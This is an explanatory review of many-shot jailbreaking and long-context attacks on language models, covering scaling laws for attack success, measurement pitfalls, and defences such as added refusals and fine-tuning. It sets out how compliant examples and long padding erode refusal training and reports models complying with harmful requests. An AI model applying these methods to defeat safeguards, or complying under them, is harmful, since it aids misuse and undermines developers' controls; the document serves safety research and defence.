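# When Testing an AI Model's Capability Is Also an Attack on Its Safeguards

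## How a capability test can also be an attack

Developers test large language models to find out what they can do, and add safeguards to keep them from helping people cause harm. Some of these tests have the same form as certain attacks on the safeguards. A researcher can turn such a test into an attack by replacing its harmless material with harmful material.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran a harmless and a harmful version of the same test on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. In the harmless version, they filled the prompt with solved questions from public collections such as TriviaQA, added an unsolved one at the end, and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. In the harmful version, the examples showed an assistant complying with requests the model would normally refuse. The prompt ended with another such request,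 and they measured the probability of a compliant answer. Both probabilities rose with the number of examples along the same kind of curve, though a developer would welcome the rise only in the harmless version. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the attack's curve again in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

### Examples, context and reasoning

Both tests in the pair measure in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this ability systematically on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Each worked example in the prompt is called a "shot". GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% in the few-shot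 setting, which usually meant 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, and the larger models often gained more from examples.

They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The difference may not matter much for an attack, because examples of compliance only have to lead the model to answer the last request, not teach it anything about the subject.

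The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits the number of examples in a prompt. Context windows are measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's own summary of the work on Claude 2.0, puts windows at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. It reports that some models had windows of a million tokens or more by April 2024. Longer windows made possible "many-shot" prompts, which contain dozens to hundreds of examples and sometimes thousands.

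Adding more examples to a prompt eventually stops helping. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama models sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per category (roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all), then levelled off. Just shuffling the examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3%. A 70-billion-parameter model gained more from short prompts, but the smaller model caught up as prompts grew, and the larger one got worse at the greatest length. These results are preliminary, the models date from 2024, and the scaling curves come mostly from one data set. Still, they are a reason not to treat the ability to learn from examples as a single quantity that only goes up.

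A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Operators can often adjust how much it writes, which is called its reasoning effort or inference-time compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on over 100 experts, attributes particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science to this technique.

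### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is anything a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the model. In refusal training, developers adjust the weights so that the model declines harmful requests, usually by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. They also write attacks and train the model to withstand them. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as checks on who holds an account, or classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, in the hope that one will block what another misses.

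A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define this more formally in *Jailbroken*. An attacker takes a request P that the model has learned to refuse and submits an altered version, P′, to try to get a response that is on topic for P. Their definition doesn't require the response to be accurate or useful, and they did not grade for either, so a model that answers badly still counts as jailbroken.

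According to Bengio and colleagues, many leading models resisted most well-known jailbreaks as of early 2026, but attackers kept finding new ones. One crowd-sourced effort had collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

### Two ways to measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this rate misleads. Because it counts requests rather than attempts, a researcher who tries each request many times and accepts any success will report a higher rate for the same model. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that the model answers once in a hundred tries therefore has a 98% chance of being answered at least once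 in 392 tries. The paper uses 392 because Huang and colleagues had allowed their own method that many responses per request while scoring a rival method on one.

They also sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, without altering them to get past its safeguards. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The figure is this high partly because many of the requests wouldn't break a company's rules under any reasonable reading.

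The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful help, is another source of error. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. The measured rate will then average tα + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other. A stronger model's answers also look different to a judge, so any claim that a more capable model is easier or harder to jailbreak has to rule out judge error as the explanation.

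Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular answer, so a lower value means a likelier answer. Anil and colleagues averaged it over many pairs of harmful requests and compliant responses. Researchers can use it to detect a safeguard weakening before it fails. If extra examples raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 6.9, while a hundred trials would most likely produce no harmful answers in either case.

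The measure tracks particular answers, so it can miss the same help given in other words. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every company provides. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for that reason.

### Why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023 that researchers still use. One is competing objectives. A model first learns to continue text plausibly, then to follow instructions, then to refuse harmful requests. When a harmful request is worded plainly, the model usually refuses. But if an attacker words it so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or produce very improbable text, the model may comply.

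To test this, they took attacks based on the idea and changed only the part that was supposed to make them succeed. On 32 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, one attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6% and another's from 25% to zero. These are differences of only five and eight requests, but both rates fell, as the explanation predicts.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Safety training uses a smaller and narrower body of text than the training that gives a model its general abilities. A model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training did not cover, and it answers them as it would any other request. For example, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could understand disguised requests and answered about a third of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar pattern, in which chatbots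 are more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are scarce in training data.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations remain hypotheses about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Still, the idea of a gap in coverage remains useful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to test whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination. Many-shot attacks fit Wei and colleagues' explanations less well. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats them as a kind of adaptation that harmful examples cause while the model processes its prompt, which places the weakness in the model's learning ability itself.

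Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger will not remove either problem. The competition between objectives comes from how developers train models, whatever their size, and the gap in coverage may widen as models gain abilities that nobody thought to include in safety training. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, if a model can read a disguised request but the classifier protecting it cannot, the classifier cannot block the request.

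Their own data also contain a counterexample. The most successful role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 75% of those to GPT-4. GPT-4, the more capable model, was harder to fool with this simple trick, even though complicated attacks worked better on it. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 a great deal of safety training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

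### Three relations between test and attack

If an attack depends on a capability that keeps growing, safeguards will become predictably less effective only if attack success rises with the capability regularly enough to forecast and safeguards improve more slowly. The expected outcome depends on how the capability test and the attack are related.

Sometimes a capability test and an attack differ only in content, as in the pair on Claude 2.0. The case for calling the test an attack looks strongest here, because whatever makes a model better at learning from harmless examples may also make it better at learning from harmful ones. Anil and colleagues warn that if the same internal mechanisms support both, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging the useful ability.

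In other cases, the attack works only if the model already has the capability. The model must be able to decode a disguised request for the disguise to work, and it needs a long context window to fit hundreds of examples. These attacks probably have a rough capability threshold. They fail when the model is not capable enough to follow them, but once it is, further ability may add little to the success rate.

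An attack's usefulness can also depend on the model's ability. Models may lose some skill when they answer through a jailbreak, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. If more capable models have more skill left after this loss, attacks can become more dangerous even when their success rate stays the same. Long reasoning is harder to classify, since a model could use the extra text to consider whether to answer or to work out the answer.

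Finally, the capability being tested may belong to the attacker rather than the target. One language model can write jailbreaks for another, so a test of persuasion or planning may also measure skill at attacking. The attack's success then depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacking model and its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that stronger models attack better, but that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. If only the target improves, it should therefore become harder to attack. The risk grows when an older model stays in use while better attackers appear.

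The answer matters for two practices that companies and governments use to decide whether a model is safe to release. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. The results can determine which safeguards a release needs. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

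A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument relies on safeguards, it has to show that they hold at the model's actual level of capability, which may be higher than the level at which anyone last tested them.

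## Learning from examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to try to overcome a model's refusal training. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Anil and colleagues at Anthropic. Newer models have replaced all those in the study, so its success rates are out of date. Researchers still use its equation for how the attack strengthens as the number of examples grows. The equation also helps show whether safety training can keep up with a model's ability to learn.

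### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues tested five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. They looked for three kinds of bad behaviour. Some tests ended with a request for harmful help, for example with disinformation. Others ended with a yes-or-no question about personality, where one answer would suit a psychopath. The rest ended with an ordinary question, such as one about buying a guitar, and the researchers counted how often the model replied with an insult.

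Claude 2.0 went from refusing almost all harmful requests to often complying with them. The table gives the percentage of requests it answered in each category.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
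| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

According to the paper's summary, 5 examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 and 256 had a consistent effect. The longest prompts for harmful requests were nearly 70,000 tokens long, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Other behaviours took fewer examples. About 8 produced insults more than half the time, and with roughly 128, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time.

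Claude 2.0 also classified whether each response was a refusal. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses, so classification errors cannot explain a rise from under 1% to over 70%. A separate group within the team then repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing attacks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best attack that HarmBench's creators had tried through the model's public interface succeeded on 2%.

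If 205 examples take up nearly 70,000 tokens, each averages about 340 tokens. A 4,000-token window, typical at the start of 2023, would hold about 12 of them. That is too few for the attack to work often, since Claude 2.0 answered at most 6% of requests in any category at 16 examples. A million-token window would hold nearly 3,000. Developers had good reasons to lengthen the window, such as letting models find facts in long documents, but doing so also exposed a weakness that hadn't shown up with short prompts.

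The examples did not always have to cover the subject of the final request. This matters for subjects such as biological weapons, because an attacker who lacks the knowledge cannot write examples about them. When Anil and colleagues left the target subject out of the examples, the attack succeeded less often in most categories, but its success rate still rose as the number of examples increased. Under some conditions the attack failed completely.

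The harmless version of the test used six public question sets and the model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make Claude 2.0, and it gave the same kind of curve. Curves with the same shape can have different causes, and the paper presents the match as only some evidence of a shared mechanism.

They also derived how such a curve could arise. In their simplified model, one component of the network averages information from all the examples, and the rest of the network acts on that average. The variance of an average of n random draws shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit does too. The derivation does not depend on whether the examples are harmful. They left it to others to check whether real models work this way.

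Some later results fit this explanation less well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that in open Llama and Qwen models the length of the prompt mattered more than the number or content of the examples, and that attacks sometimes succeeded less often as the number of examples grew. At least part of those models' vulnerability may come from how they handle long prompts, not from what they learn from the examples.

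### The power law

Anil and colleagues fitted their results with this equation:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and NLL is the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers, so a lower value means a more effective attack. The other three terms describe the model:

- C sets the starting height of the curve. With one example and K at zero, the NLL equals C.
- α, the exponent, is the speed of learning. Each doubling of n divides the first part of the equation by 2^α. If α is 0.5, each doubling removes about 29% of it.
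- K is a floor. The NLL gets closer to K as n grows but never falls below it.

When K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a chart with logarithmic axes. A developer can therefore measure the NLL on short prompts, where the attack almost never succeeds, and extend the line to estimate how long a successful prompt would have to be.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why α matters so much. Suppose that K is zero and that the attack works once the NLL has fallen to a target L. Solving the equation for n gives the number of examples the attacker needs:

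n = (C/L)^(1/α)

With C = 100, α = 0.5 and L = 10, the attacker needs 10², or 100, examples. If safety training doubles C to 200, the attacker needs 20², or 400. If the next model receives equally good safety training, C is still 200, but if it also learns faster, with α = 0.6, the number drops to 20^(1/0.6), or about 147, so a modest gain in learning speed cancels most of the benefit of doubling C.

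By the same formula, raising C protects a model far better if it learns slowly from examples (a small α) than if it learns quickly. If α were only 0.1, doubling C would multiply the number of examples needed by 2^10, or 1,024. The attack would then probably no longer fit in any context window, so raising C would be enough.

A higher floor would help more reliably. With C = 100, α = 0.5 and L = 10 as before, raising K from 0 to 5 increases the number of examples needed from 100 to 400. If K reaches 10, no number of examples is enough.

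### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured the curve repeatedly while training Claude models to be helpful and harmless. They trained the models first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample conversations, and then with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own responses. They found that both methods raised C, but neither lowered α or significantly changed K.

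Reinforcement learning can also change how confident a model is in all its answers, which might raise the NLL of harmful ones without making the model any safer. When the model's confidence was adjusted directly to check for this, the adjustment accounted for only a small part of the increase in C.

The researchers then trained models against the attack itself. The training prompts contained up to 10 examples and always ended with a harmless response, and the test prompts contained up to 30. C rose again, while α hardly changed. After enough supervised fine-tuning, examples of harmful answers still made further harmful answers more likely. Examples of harmless answers no longer made further harmless answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them.

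A higher C may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. But attackers can lower C again. When Anil and colleagues combined the examples with another known jailbreak, the attack succeeded more often at every prompt length they tried. Changing the format of the dialogue also changed C but left α about the same. In the illustration above, an attacker who halves C from 200 to 100 again needs 100 examples instead of 400.

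The effect of model size is less settled. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given success rate. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a more capable model is easier to attack in this way. But it comes from one company's models, and the paper describes their sizes only with labels from "tiny" to "huge".

An appendix to the same paper suggests a more complicated pattern. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, results on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems fitted an equation in which α is the same at every size. The larger models did better because their floor was lower. The equation did not fit the results on the questions about psychopathy. Size may therefore speed up learning on some tasks and not on others, so a developer who wants to know how fast a new model learns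 harmful behaviour has to measure that directly.

### A Bayesian account

The power law describes the curve but doesn't explain what the model does with the examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives an alternative from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In this account, a model learns many tasks in training and starts each prompt with a probability for each task, called its prior. Each example then raises the probability of the tasks that make it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

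For a jailbreak, the model in effect weighs two possibilities: that the assistant in the text refuses harmful requests, and that it complies with them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

odds after n examples = prior odds × r^n

The likelihood ratio r is how many times more likely each example is if the assistant complies than if it refuses. Arora and colleagues' full equation also has a term for how much the model learns from each example, and it allows for some uncertainty about the answer even when the task is clear.

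Suppose that the prior odds of compliance are one in a million and r is 1.2. Because 1.2^76 is slightly more than a million, the odds become even after about 76 examples. If safety training lowers the prior odds by a factor of a thousand, to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 114 examples to reach even odds, which is only 38 more.

The probability of compliance also rises suddenly. In the one-in-a-million case, it is below 1% at 50 examples but about 99% at 100. A developer who stopped testing at 50 would see the model comply in roughly one of a hundred attempts and could easily conclude that it was safe.

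Arora and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing Meta's base model with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They used three personality tests and a set of many-shot attacks built from HarmBench. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples, the probability it gave to the harmful task still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. They concluded that the training had reduced how readily the model starts to behave harmfully, but not its ability to learn harmful behaviour from examples.

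The researchers had more control in experiments on small models that they trained themselves. They trained the models on text from five artificial sources with different statistical patterns, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. A small amount of fine-tuning changed the models' prior over the sources but left their knowledge of the other four largely intact. More fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too, and larger models needed more of it before they stopped picking up the unwanted patterns from examples in the prompt. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the models' knowledge of all five sources, including the one it was supposed to favour.

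These results suggest that enough training can make a behaviour harder to learn, though the training may also impair behaviour the developer wants. Arora and colleagues suggest that real safety training may fall short because developers use so little computing power for it compared with the original training.

### How much protection safety training adds

Under both laws, safety training increases the number of examples an attacker needs, but an attacker with a long enough context window can still supply them. The size of the increase differs between the two laws.

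Lowering the initial probability of harmful behaviour from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles its negative log-likelihood. Under the simple Bayesian law with r = 1.2, this doubles the number of examples needed for even odds, from 76 to about 152. Under the power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0, it quadruples the number. Whenever α is below 1, the power law predicts a greater benefit from safety training than the Bayesian law does.

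Faster learning reduces the protection in both cases. In the Bayesian example, a model with prior odds of one in a billion needs 114 examples when r is 1.2 but only 79 when r is 1.3, almost as few as the 76 it needed before the extra safety training.

Arora and colleagues tested which law predicts better by fitting each one to the first 5% of every learning curve and using it to predict the other 95%. The average error, as a fraction of the average true probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law. The Bayesian law's lower error is useful because developers want to predict the effect of long prompts from short ones. But the test covered only the small models trained on artificial text, the largest of which had about 114 million parameters.

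They also fitted the laws to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and the difference was not statistically significant. This tested how well each law fits a whole curve, which is easier than predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. They do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, since equations with no Bayesian basis fitted the data equally well.

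Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the two ideas. They kept the Bayesian odds but assumed that each new example adds less evidence than the one before:

log odds after n examples = b + γ·n^s

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, which is negative for a behaviour that safety training has suppressed. γ is the strength of the evidence, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their value. The model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour once the evidence outweighs b.

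The researchers tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of yes-or-no personality questions and up to 128 examples. They also changed the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. This made the model switch to the new behaviour after fewer or more examples. Across different steering strengths, the predicted number of examples needed for the switch closely matched the observed number, with a correlation of 0.97. The same approach worked on a harmless task, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the mood of sentences from financial news.

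The combined equation resolves much of the disagreement about safety training. If s is 0.5, doubling the size of b quadruples the number of examples needed, as in the power law. If s is 1, doubling it only doubles the number, as in the simple Bayesian law. The protection a developer gets therefore depends on how quickly examples lose their value for that model and behaviour. In either case, the switch from refusing to complying can be abrupt. Bigelow and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions with a few fixed answers, so the equation still needs testing on larger models and on long, open-ended answers.

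### Defences that change the prompt

Developers can also defend against many-shot jailbreaking by adding text to a prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tested two versions of this defence on Claude 2.0. Without a defence, attacks with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding 20 examples of refusals before the attack lowered the rate only to 54%, but adding a written warning before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. The researchers did not measure whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and they recommended testing this before relying on the warning.

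A 2026 defence suggests that the refusals may have been in the wrong place. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues added a single example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of the prompt. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, the attack's success rate on HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. It fell only to 58% when the same refusal was at the start of the prompt, and to 42.5% when it was in the middle.

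They propose that harmful examples gradually change how the model represents the final request. They measured the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model on the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. At first the activity resembled the models' usual response to harmful requests, and with each increase it moved closer to their response to harmless ones. On this view, a refusal placed just before the answer pushes the activity back. They support the idea with a calculation that treats each example as a small training step, an approximation that holds only while the steps are small.

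The defence also kept the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B at or below 4.2% as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. It lowered the model's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability from 33.9 to 33.6, and raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. A rival defence that retrains the model raised those two refusal rates to 28% and 17%.

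*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* gives 63.5% as the undefended success rate at 32 examples in one place and at 64 in another, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The four attacks it covers are also older than the defence. An attacker who knew that the defence adds a fixed refusal after every prompt could try to write a prompt that makes the model ignore the refusal.

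Newer models resist the attack better even without such a defence. In the same tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 10% of requests after 32 harmful examples. After 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 answered 12.1%. Claude 2.0 had answered 39% to 73% after 205 examples, but with different requests and a different judge, so the figures show only a rough trend. Researchers have also tried increasing models' reasoning effort as a defence.

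In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found that small numbers of plain harmful demonstrations no longer worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but a reframed version succeeded on 24% of HarmBench requests. One would expect this result from mismatched generalization, the gap in coverage that Wei and colleagues described.

### Has anyone lowered the exponent?

An ideal defence would bring α close to zero for harmful behaviour and leave it unchanged for everything else. A developer could then lengthen the context window or improve in-context learning without weakening the safeguard. Defences that change the prompt may come close to this in practice, since the attack success rate against the 2026 defence stayed low as the number of examples grew. But the tests of that defence measured success rates, which cannot show whether it slowed the learning, raised the floor or just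 raised the starting point by a large amount.

One fine-tuning experiment has directly lowered the exponent, but only over a limited range. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations. The researchers also tested input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes the markers that would make an attacker's made-up dialogue look like a real one.

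Fine-tuning weakened the effect of adding examples to the prompt on all four test sets. On three of them, further examples no longer made harmful answers more likely. After 48 examples of insults, the original model responded appropriately 3% to 4% of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. On one set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate responses from about 55% to 98%.

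This contradicts the finding that fine-tuning Claude leaves α unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery believe their method worked because the training data included attacks designed to evade input sanitization. Without those, the fine-tuned model resisted only attacks like the ones it had trained on.

Prompt lengths may also explain part of the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, which showed whether the protection carried over to longer attacks. The Llama training data included attacks with 49 or more examples, but the tests stopped at 48. The flat slope shows that the model resisted attacks no longer than those in its training data, a weaker result than resisting longer ones.

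The evidence that ordinary in-context learning survived fine-tuning comes mainly from one task. The model had to work out from examples that it should label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. It did this equally well before and after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data included some number-sequence tasks to preserve this ability, so the result may not apply to translation, classification or other tasks that people teach with examples.

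The model's general conversational ability did not change significantly, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. In long ordinary conversations, however, the two AI judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style and expect more varied training conversations to reduce it.

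On the fourth test set, each added example still made the fine-tuned model slightly more likely to give a harmful answer. From this trend, the researchers estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. That was four times the context window in their experiments but is a small part of a million-token window. They suggest that fine-tuning on longer attacks might extend the protection.

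## Using long contexts

A long context window gives an attacker room for many examples, but a long prompt can also weaken refusal even when everything in it except the request is harmless. The surrounding text might be a novel, a set of web pages or the record of a task the model has been working on. Researchers measure this effect by adapting benchmarks for how well a model handles long texts.

### What long-context benchmarks measure

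In the simplest benchmark, the needle in a haystack, testers hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on understanding long texts, reports that leading models do this almost perfectly. Researchers have moved on to harder tests, such as OpenAI's MRCR, which has several needles.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists a window of a million tokens. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model scores 100% on the eight-needle MRCR test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% over the same ranges.

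Combining facts is harder for models than finding them. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests whether a model can combine information from across a large collection of documents. With 128,000 tokens of documents, GPT-5 scored 82.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2. With a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the best score, 50.7. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Other benchmarks test whether an agent can keep working as the record of its earlier steps grows. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks inside a long history of earlier interactions. The agents mostly failed by losing track of the objective and repeating themselves, even though the information they needed was still in the context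 window.

Small errors also add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it would finish 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared this kind of curve with two others on 10,664 agent runs and found that it fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held steady up to a critical length and then collapsed, so a test with shorter tasks would not have detected the collapse.

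### Why a safety test needs two curves

To turn such a benchmark into a safety test, researchers keep a harmful request fixed and vary the length and kind of the harmless text around it. At each length they record how often the model refuses and how well it can still do the task.

They need both curves because a model that has lost track of the request may look safe. Suppose that a model refuses a share r of harmful requests and completes a share s of the ones it doesn't refuse. The share of harmful requests it carries out is then:

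h = (1 − r)·s

In a hypothetical example, a model given short prompts refuses 80% of requests and completes 90% of the rest, so h, the share of all requests it completes, is 18%. Given long prompts, it refuses only 40% but completes just 30% of the rest, so h is still 18%. A test that counted only completed requests would miss that the model refuses half as often in long prompts. If the next model also refused 40% of requests in long prompts but completed 90% of the rest, h would rise to 54%.

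Refusals alone can also mislead, because a confused model may give up on a task in words that a judge counts as a refusal. Researchers can check for this by giving the model harmless tasks of the same kind at the same context lengths. If it also fails at those, its failures on harmful tasks are poor evidence of a working safeguard.

### Requests about long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, on 1,543 requests with and without a long document. Crowd workers collected web pages on sensitive subjects, averaging 5,424 words per request, and wrote requests about them that might draw an unsafe response. Every model gave safe responses less often with the document. GPT-4o's safety rate fell from 73.7% to 40.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74.2% to 13.4%, which moved it from second to seventh place among the eight open models.

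The scoring accounts for part of the drop. Lu and colleagues tried each request both before and after the document, and counted the model as safe only if both responses were safe. Without the document, one safe response was enough. If the document had no effect, this difference could at most double a model's unsafe share. Claude 3.5 Haiku was safe on 89.9% of requests without the document, so the stricter scoring alone could have lowered its rate to 79.8%, close to the 77.7% it scored with the document. The stricter scoring alone could have lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate only to 48.4%, so the document must have caused much of its drop.

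Lu and colleagues also varied the content and length of the text separately. At a fixed length, random words and documents on other subjects had similar effects, but all four models tested were least safe when the document was about the subject of the request. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, which suggests that the subject of the text affected their safety more than its length did.

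These tests scored responses only as safe or unsafe, so they give only one of the two curves. A model that had lost the ability to help would have scored as safer than it was.

### Refusal and ability in agents

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured both curves. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out harmful or harmless tasks with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions of 44 tasks, which all the models could do when the prompt was short, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. The table gives the results for random tokens.

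| Model | Stated context window | Score on harmless tasks as padding grew | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 percentage points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
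| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | Stayed very high |

Grok 4 Fast shows why the completion rate on harmful tasks is not enough to judge a model's safety. With the longest padding, it completed almost no harmful tasks, but it also completed no harmless ones and refused far less often than it had originally. (*When Refusals Fail* gives its final refusal rate as about 10% in one place and half the original 80% in another.) Its ability to complete tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of its stated context window.

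GPT-4.1-nano's results could be misread in the opposite way. Its refusal rate rose, but its score on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, its refusal rate came back down while its ability kept declining.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is closer to the case that should worry developers. It kept most of its ability, and its scores on harmful tasks rose slightly over the first 50,000 tokens, possibly because it refused a little less often. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety fell faster than ability as the context grew in most of the models tested, with one exception where ability fell too.

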